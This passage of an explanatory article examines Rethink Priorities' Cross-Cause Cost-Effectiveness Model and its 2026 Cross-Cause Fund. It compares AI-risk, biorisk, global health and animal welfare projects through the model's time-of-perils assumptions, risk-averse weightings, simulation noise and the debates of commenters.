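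| Aligned AI makes humanity safe | 7. It can solve the other existential risks. 8. It stops misaligned AI. 9. It stays aligned indefinitely. 10. Bad actors never control it. 11. No unknown dangers remain. |
| The future is large and good | 12. Aligned AI creates a great deal of value. 13. Human and human-descended lives are good. 14. Animal lives are not too bad. 15. Digital minds matter and their lives are not too bad. 16. Humanity meets no aliens. |
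| Morality gives this future great weight | 17. Value adds up across individuals. 18. Future lives count for nearly as much as present ones, or at least don't count for less and less over time. |

If all 18 premises were necessary and independent, the whole argument would have a 0.00038% chance of holding if each premise had a 50% chance of being true, and a 0.56% chance if each had a 75% chance. Bernard offered these numbers only as an illustration. The premises are probably correlated, since an AI that can solve other existential risks is also more likely to be able to stop a misaligned AI.

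Bernard also warned that the calculation is subject to the multiple-stage fallacy. People can make almost any claim look improbable by splitting it into many steps and giving each a middling probability. They tend to forget that later steps become more likely if the earlier ones are true, and that there may be other routes to the same conclusion. At 90% each, the 18 premises would have a 15% chance of all being true.

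When a reader asked which premises were weakest, Bernard answered that the argument needs only the four main claims, and felt least sure about the second, that AI will make humanity safe. Bernard thought the least plausible premise was that there are no unknown dangers. Some known dangers could also be hard to remove. For example, if biological weapons are easier to make than to defend against, even a very capable AI might need more surveillance than people would accept.

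A CCM user expresses the second claim by setting low risks for later eras. An unsure user can run the tool with and without a time of perils and weight the results by their credence in each. In the constant-population example, a 10% credence in the time of perils gives an expected future of about 8,650 years over the million-year horizon, compared with 500 years without it. A credence of 0.56% still nearly doubles the 500 years, while one of 0.00038% adds about four months. The result therefore depends heavily on whether the time of perils is "very unlikely" or "absurdly unlikely", and Bernard's list isn't enough to decide between them.

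### The dispute over the far future

One critic of the CCM thought its defaults missed almost all the value at stake. In the critic's view, settlers might travel at nearly the speed of light and use the energy of whole stars to support digital minds, so surviving the time of perils would secure the equivalent of 10^70 happy human lives. The critic feared that the tool would undervalue long-term work by a factor of more than 10^20 relative to the short-term effects it counts for other causes. A reader of Thorstad's post *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* similarly argued that civilisation could grow to be more than a billion times as valuable per century as ours with even a small share of the sun's energy.

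Rethink Priorities agreed that the CCM underestimates the expected value of the far future. Users can enter near-light-speed travel or a quintillion minds per star, and they can represent faster or happier minds by raising the population, but they can't enter a growth pattern other than static or cubic. The model also breaks down in the very far future and omits the end of the universe. The team added that larger populations would not change the basic choice. Existential-risk work already has an enormous expected value over a long horizon, and the open question is whether a donor should accept its small chance of success.

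Grilo replied to the critic that a future of 10^70 lives requires an almost unbelievably low lasting extinction risk. With ten billion people who each live a century, the risk would have to be about 10^−60 per century. A larger population would help, but humanity would have to survive a very long time to reach it. The critic answered that risk would probably fall to basically zero, and that most of the expected value lies in futures where it does, even if they are unlikely. Grilo objected that people are bad at assigning tiny probabilities. They may treat futures of 10^50 and 10^70 lives as about equally likely, when under some distributions the larger one is 10^40 times less likely.

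Grilo also doubted that anyone today can make an astronomically valuable future much more likely. The measurable effects of health projects fade within decades, and Grilo expected the same of other projects. Ryan Greenblatt disagreed and thought a time of perils quite likely, because AI could bring many new technologies quickly. Another commenter argued that if most of the danger falls in the next few centuries, it should be comparatively easy to reduce. Grilo answered that faster change also makes the results of our actions harder to predict.

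The comparison with health projects seems weak for extinction, which is permanent. If a project prevents extinction, every later year of human life depends on that success. But the project may only delay extinction by a decade, and the risks the CCM assigns to later years determine how often that happens. A user who shares Grilo's doubts could raise those risks or choose an earlier cutoff.

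## Reading the results: AI risk against health and animal welfare

A long future can make an AI project look enormously valuable, but a donor still has to compare it with other uses of the money. Mo Putera tried out the CCM's default projects after the release and recorded these results:

| Project | Average DALYs per $1,000 | Simulations with no effect | Range under risk-averse weightings |
|---|---|---|---|
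| Direct cash transfers | 1.7 | 0% | 1 to 2 |
| GiveWell's funding bar | 21 | 0% | 16 to 21 |
| Shrimp campaign | 7.8 | 81% | 0 to 8 |
| Carp campaign | 36 | 69% | 2 to 36 |
| Chicken campaign | 719 | 19% | 221 to 717 |
| Nanotechnology safety megaproject | 73 | Over 99.9% | −10 to 73 |
| Portfolio of biorisk projects | 132 | Over 99.9% | 0 to 132 |
| AI misalignment megaproject | 154 | Over 99.6% | −56 to 154 |

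GiveWell's funding bar is roughly the cost-effectiveness a charity needs before GiveWell will support it. In the model, the AI megaproject was about seven times as cost-effective as the bar and about a fifth as cost-effective as the chicken campaign. The health figures are rough, so they are weak evidence that the AI project exceeds the bar.

The AI average also depends on very few simulations. Leaving out the most extreme 0.1% of them, about 150 out of 150,000, lowers it from 154 to 27, and leaving out the most extreme 1% lowers it to zero.

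Vasco Grilo noticed that a default project on natural disasters came out about as cost-effective as the two AI projects, although natural disasters arguably pose a vastly smaller extinction risk. Grilo took this as a reason to put very little trust in the existential-risk defaults.

A later cutoff can change the ranking completely. Using inputs its team found plausible, Rethink Priorities concluded that existential-risk projects have by far the highest expected value in the long term. With a million-year cutoff, the hand-calculated megaproject does about ten times as much good per dollar as the chicken campaign under the time-of-perils scenario, but far less if the risk stays high. Someone who uses the CCM to argue that AI safety beats animal welfare therefore has to defend a view about extinction risk in the distant future as well as a view about the project.

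### What the risk-averse weightings do

The last column of the table shows the lowest and highest values after the tool adjusts each result for different attitudes to risk. Some of these attitudes favor AI work and others count against it.

A donor averse to the worst outcomes compares how likely the world is to end up in a terrible state with and without the project, and so should favor a project that prevents extinction more often than it causes it. A donor averse to making no difference or doing harm compares the project with doing nothing and gives extra weight to the cases where it fails or backfires. Aversion to poorly known odds counts against most AI projects.

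The hand calculation shows how a project with a positive average can score below zero when harms count more than benefits. In 150,000 simulations, the project prevented extinction about 28 times and caused it about 12 times, a net gain of about 16. If the donor counts each harm double, the net gain falls to about 4. If each harm counts triple, the result is about −8, which is worse than doing nothing.

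Clatterbuck reported that risk-averse models sometimes favor existential-risk work more robustly than expected value does, and sometimes favor global health. But in Putera's results, no weighting raised the AI project above its ordinary average.

Duffy set the "moderate" level of aversion to making no difference using intuition and a Twitter poll. The poll offered a choice between saving 10 lives for certain and a chance of saving 1,000. Someone who maximizes expected value takes the gamble if the chance is above 1%. About a third of the risk-averse respondents wanted a chance above 5%, and Duffy judged 5% a reasonable cutoff for moderate aversion. A person with that cutoff would give up saving 10 lives for certain only if the gamble saved more than 50 on average.

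A Twitter poll is weak evidence for choosing a setting that can reverse a ranking. The poll question also involved a 5% chance, whereas the AI megaproject changes the outcome in fewer than 0.4% of simulations. People's answers may be a poor guide to how they feel about much smaller chances.

### Counting only the next few generations

In an analysis separate from the CCM, Duffy also assessed existential-risk work without relying on a long future. To value that work, Duffy counted only people living in the next 120 to 180 years, excluded animals, and assumed that population and quality of life would stay close to today's.

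Duffy invented 12 scenarios for a $100 million project. They vary in the chance of any effect, the chance that an effect is good, the relative size of a bad effect, and how many basis points a success lowers the risk by. The table ranks them alongside campaigns to get hens out of cages and the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), which distributes bed nets.

| Project | Chance of any effect | Chance that an effect is good | Expected basis points per $1 billion | DALYs per $1,000 |
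|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario 11 | 90% | 90% | 567 | 67,125 |
| Scenario 10 | 90% | 90% | 72 | 8,525 |
| Scenario 12 | 20% | 55% | 55 | 6,320 |
| Cage-free, high animal weights | | | | 1,132 |
| Scenario 7 | 90% | 90% | 7.2 | 844 |
| Scenario 9 | 20% | 55% | 6.9 | 806 |
| Scenario 8 | 90% | 55% | 3.5 | 422 |
| Scenario 6 | 90% | 90% | 3.2 | 374 |
| Scenario 5 | 90% | 55% | 1.5 | 200 |
| Scenario 4 | 90% | 90% | 1.6 | 188 |
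| Scenario 3 | 90% | 55% | 0.8 | 88 |
| Cage-free, low animal weights | | | | 73 |
| Scenario 2 | 20% | 55% | 0.3 | 47 |
| AMF | | | | 19 |
| Scenario 1 | 20% | 55% | 0.2 | 13 |

To do ten times as much good as AMF, a project has to lower risk by about 1.5 basis points per $1 billion, after allowing for failure and backfire. A rough hand calculation gives a similar result. If 8 billion people are alive throughout the next 150 years, lowering risk by one basis point saves an expected 120 million years of life. At a cost of $1 billion, that is 120 DALYs per $1,000, so 1.5 basis points give 180, a little over nine times AMF's figure.

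Because the estimates are so rough, Duffy treated projects within a factor of ten of each other as competitive. The high welfare weights are close to Rethink Priorities' own and give hens an average welfare range of 0.29 if they are sentient. With these weights, only scenario 11 clearly beats cage-free campaigns by Duffy's standard, and Duffy considered it implausible, along with scenarios 10 and 12. The low weights put hens' welfare range between 0.01 and 0.04. Even with these, scenarios that lower risk by 3.5 basis points or less per $1 billion don't clearly beat the campaigns.

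Chicken campaigns score so well because a single campaign can affect a huge number of birds. Comparing AI risk work with malaria nets doesn't require deciding how much a hen matters, so that comparison may be more useful to donors who doubt the animal weights.

The chance of backfiring also affects the results. Scenarios 3 and 4 differ only in the chance that an effect is good, and raising it from 55% to 90% more than doubles the value. Clatterbuck drew the same conclusion from Duffy's work, but added that projects with very large effects on risk can still be worthwhile despite a decent chance of backfiring.

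The megaproject from the hand calculation would do poorly on this test. It lowers risk by about 0.11 basis points per $1 billion, which is worth about 13 DALYs per $1,000 over 150 years. At the CCM's default cutoff, it is worth 86 DALYs per $1,000, four times GiveWell's bar, so its advantage over health charities comes entirely from people who will live more than 150 years from now.

### Why a single run can mislead

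The CCM's results for existential-risk projects also vary by chance from one run to the next. A commenter on the EA Forum suggested that such a project might have a 1-in-100,000 chance of averting extinction. A run of 150,000 simulations would then contain an average of 1.5 in which the project averts extinction. About 22% of runs would contain none, so the estimated chance would be zero. Nearly a fifth would contain three or more, so the estimate would be at least double the true chance.

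The hand-calculated megaproject is less extreme, with about 40 relevant simulations per run, but its good and bad effects partly cancel, which makes the net result noisier. The true average is 86 DALYs per $1,000, but in roughly a third of runs, chance alone would put the result outside the range of about 50 to 120.

Allowing a long future makes this much worse. Each relevant simulation then draws its own speed of expansion and time until extinction. The team explained that a 1% change in the rate of cubic growth can make a huge difference over 50,000 years. One simulation with an exceptionally large future can outweigh all the others, so the average is negative if the project backfires in that simulation. If a quarter of effects are backfires, roughly a quarter of runs may have a negative average.

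When Rethink Priorities allowed for a long future, its averages swung between positive and negative and settled only after billions of simulations. If the chance of averting extinction is 1 in 100,000, extinction is averted in about 10,000 of a billion simulations, so the estimated chance is usually within about 1% of the true one. Soon after the release, the team said it planned to let users change the number of simulations.

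The same commenter proposed calculating the project's effect on the probability of extinction separately from the value of avoiding extinction, then multiplying the two to get the project's average value. One can often work out the effect on the probability directly, and the CCM could use all 150,000 simulations to estimate the value of avoiding extinction. The usual method would need about 15 billion simulations to get 150,000 relevant draws.

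This would be a large improvement, but multiplying the two parts' averages works only if the parts are independent. It gives the wrong answer if, for example, projects are more likely to backfire in larger futures. Very rare, very large futures would also still dominate the second part. The team said it was working on more direct calculations where possible.

A user can check for this problem by running the same settings several times. If the average changes sign or varies several-fold, the result from any single run means very little. A stable average shows that there were enough simulations, but the inputs could still be wrong.

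Extreme values also matter for less speculative projects. Rethink Priorities found that some results too rare and extreme to fit on its charts could account for a large share of a project's expected value. An input's upper limit can therefore matter more than the middle of its range, and people often choose these limits rather arbitrarily.

### Whether the comparison is fair

The CCM assumes that its inputs are independent, which can affect comparisons between causes. For example, Rethink Priorities suggested that if shrimp turn out to matter a great deal, digital minds might seem more likely too, which would raise the possible population around each star. The values of shrimp welfare and AI safety would then rise together, but the CCM draws them separately. When a commenter raised the general problem, the team agreed that users have to adjust the results for whatever the model leaves out,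 but argued that the model still gives them a better starting point.

Another commenter pointed out that the CCM seems to draw new values for every project, even for facts that two projects share. As an invented example, suppose shrimp have a 40% chance of being sentient. Project A averts 10 DALYs and project B averts 8 if shrimp are sentient, and neither averts any if they aren't. Project A can therefore never do worse than B. But if the CCM draws sentience separately for each project, B comes out ahead in 24% of the comparisons, because shrimp are sentient in B's draw and not in A's.

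The averages are still correct, at 4 for A and 3.2 for B, so this problem doesn't affect a donor who looks only at expected value. But it makes A's advantage look less certain than it is, and the commenter thought it might change how projects rank for risk-averse donors.

The CCM counts long-run effects only for existential-risk work, which is a more serious problem for AI. Rethink Priorities based this choice on the value people traditionally credit to each cause, but the comparison is still uneven. Grilo noted that a later cutoff makes the imbalance worse, because it raises only the value of existential-risk projects.

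The omitted effects could be tiny and still matter. If extinction would mean losing 8 trillion years of life, lowering its probability by 2.6 in a trillion is worth 21 DALYs, about what the CCM estimates for a $1,000 donation at GiveWell's bar. That donation would do twice as much good as estimated if it also lowered the probability of extinction by that amount, perhaps by making a country slightly richer or more stable, and no net good if it raised the probability by the same amount. Nobody could measure an effect that small, but even the hand-calculated megaproject lowers the risk by only about 11 in a trillion per $1,000.

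Grilo suggested assessing health projects by their effect on humanity's long-term path, and cited Carl Shulman's argument about saving a child 10,000 years ago, when perhaps 7 million people were alive. The extra person might have brought forward all later progress by 1/500,000 of a year. With 7 billion people alive at the end of that period, this would add 14,000 years of life, 700 times the 20 years the child gained directly.

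Greenblatt replied that merely speeding everything up has a negligible effect on the long-term future, and wanted a more specific mechanism. He also thought most of today's risk comes from human activity, which faster progress wouldn't reduce. His reply seems a fair objection to counting growth as a large benefit of health work, but it doesn't show that the total effect on extinction risk is below a few parts in a trillion.

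### How the 2026 Cross-Cause Fund treats AI

Rethink Priorities' newer model handles some of these problems differently. In announcing the fund, Rethink Priorities said that it builds on the Moral Weight Project, the CURVE series and the later portfolio tools, but didn't name the CCM. However, the CCM was part of the CURVE series, and Rethink Priorities says the fund's staff come largely from the team behind the CCM. The fund therefore continues the same line of research, but this doesn't establish that its model reuses the CCM's code or inputs.

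At launch, the model cut the value of funds outside AI safety by 40%, because an AI catastrophe or rapid change could make their work pointless. Marcus Davis, who had also helped design the CCM, said he chose the number by informally asking several people who work on AI or on comparing causes, including some at AI labs, and combining their answers with his own judgment.

Davis said that raising the discount to 90% wouldn't move much more money to AI safety. This is surprising because a 90% discount would make the other funds only a sixth as valuable as they are with a 40% discount. Rethink Priorities attributed the result to the way risk attitudes, diminishing returns and competing moral views interact. A donor who won't accept long odds still won't fund AI safety when the alternatives become less valuable. The discount also applied to work on biological and nuclear risks, so total spending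 on catastrophic risks would probably fall.

The current version gives each fund its own AI multiplier. Rethink Priorities explains that a multiplier can be above 1 if AI is likely to make a fund's work more effective, for example by speeding up research. The model separately accounts for the chance that extinction cuts the work short.

The model divides the future into six periods, the last starting 500 years from now. For each period, a user can reduce a fund's estimated effects to account for the chance that they may fade, or for uncertainty about whether they will be good or bad. Even a small weight on the last period can make catastrophic-risk funds look far better than the rest. The model largely assumes a "time of perils", in which risk is high now but later falls. Duffy acknowledged this as a weakness because risk might stay constant or rise again.

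The model combines several "worldviews", each with its own moral weights, attitude to risk and beliefs about the future, so that no single view of the future determines the results. The launch version had 14. The five that ignored effects more than 100 years away together received 30% of the weight.

The model scores the funds under each worldview, then combines the scores using six methods, down from nine at the launch. One of them, Nash bargaining, treats the worldviews as delegates negotiating over a shared budget. Rethink Priorities prefers bargaining methods because they prevent a single extreme view from determining where all the money goes. The model assigns the money $2 million at a time and lowers a fund's score as that fund receives more.

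The newer model also separates the chance that an animal matters at all from how much it matters if it does. The CCM's ordinary averages count a 50% chance that a chicken feels pain the same as certainty that it suffers half as much. Under a risk-averse worldview, the newer model can treat these cases differently because only the first is uncertain.

### What the fund pays for and what critics said

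The Cross Cause Fund's launch allocation gave 46% to animal welfare. The fund distributed more than $700,000 in its first round, according to Rethink Priorities' *Cross Cause Fund our first distribution round*. Its AI safety money goes to the Frontier AI Fund, run by the philanthropic adviser Longview Philanthropy.

Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions* says animal welfare does well because some projects help many animals cheaply and have effects that are easier to observe than those of work on catastrophic risks. Its reasons for not putting everything into AI safety include the needs of people alive today and the fact that many projects are speculative. Rethink Priorities' *Cross-Cause Fund* says the organisation is less confident in how it divides money among AI, biological and nuclear risks than in the rest of the allocation.

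One commenter doubted that 46% should go to ordinary animal welfare projects when AI might soon transform the world. Davis answered that giving to a fund doesn't commit it to today's methods, and that animal groups could use AI to monitor farms more cheaply. The commenter thought organisations change less easily than Davis suggested.

Nick Laing worried about bias, since many of the researchers had backgrounds in animal welfare or catastrophic risks and none seemed to specialise in global health. Davis replied that the project's leader, Carmen van Schoubroeck, had started out in global health research, and that health researchers had given feedback. Davis also said that no effective altruist organisation was unbiased on this question, which was why the team published its assumptions. Publishing them makes errors easier to find, but critics still need the time and expertise to look.

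Grilo asked how the team had estimated the number of hens that cage-free campaigns help. Duffy explained that the figures measured the average effect of past spending, while a donor needs to know what the next dollar will do. The team had cut one of its two estimates by 70% to allow for this, a figure Duffy called a rough guess. The exchange also uncovered a typing error in the published range of 3.6 to 22 hens per dollar, which should have been 3.6 to 29.

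Grilo also objected that the model ignores ants and termites in the soil. Changes in farming might help or harm these animals far more than chickens. Duffy said the team had no framework for including such side effects consistently across causes. Grilo found this hard to reconcile with counting effects more than 500 years away. Duffy answered that researchers already have ways to model extinction risk and broadly agree that lowering it is good, but nobody knows whether the effect on soil animals is good or bad.

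The fund's model still leaves out most indirect effects, so it shares the CCM's uneven treatment of long-run benefits. Rethink Priorities has said it will add them and is preparing a detailed analysis of how sensitive the allocation is to its inputs. Donors can already try their own assumptions in Donor Compass. Its AI question asks for a discount between 0% and 100%, but one user couldn't tell what 20% or 50% would mean.
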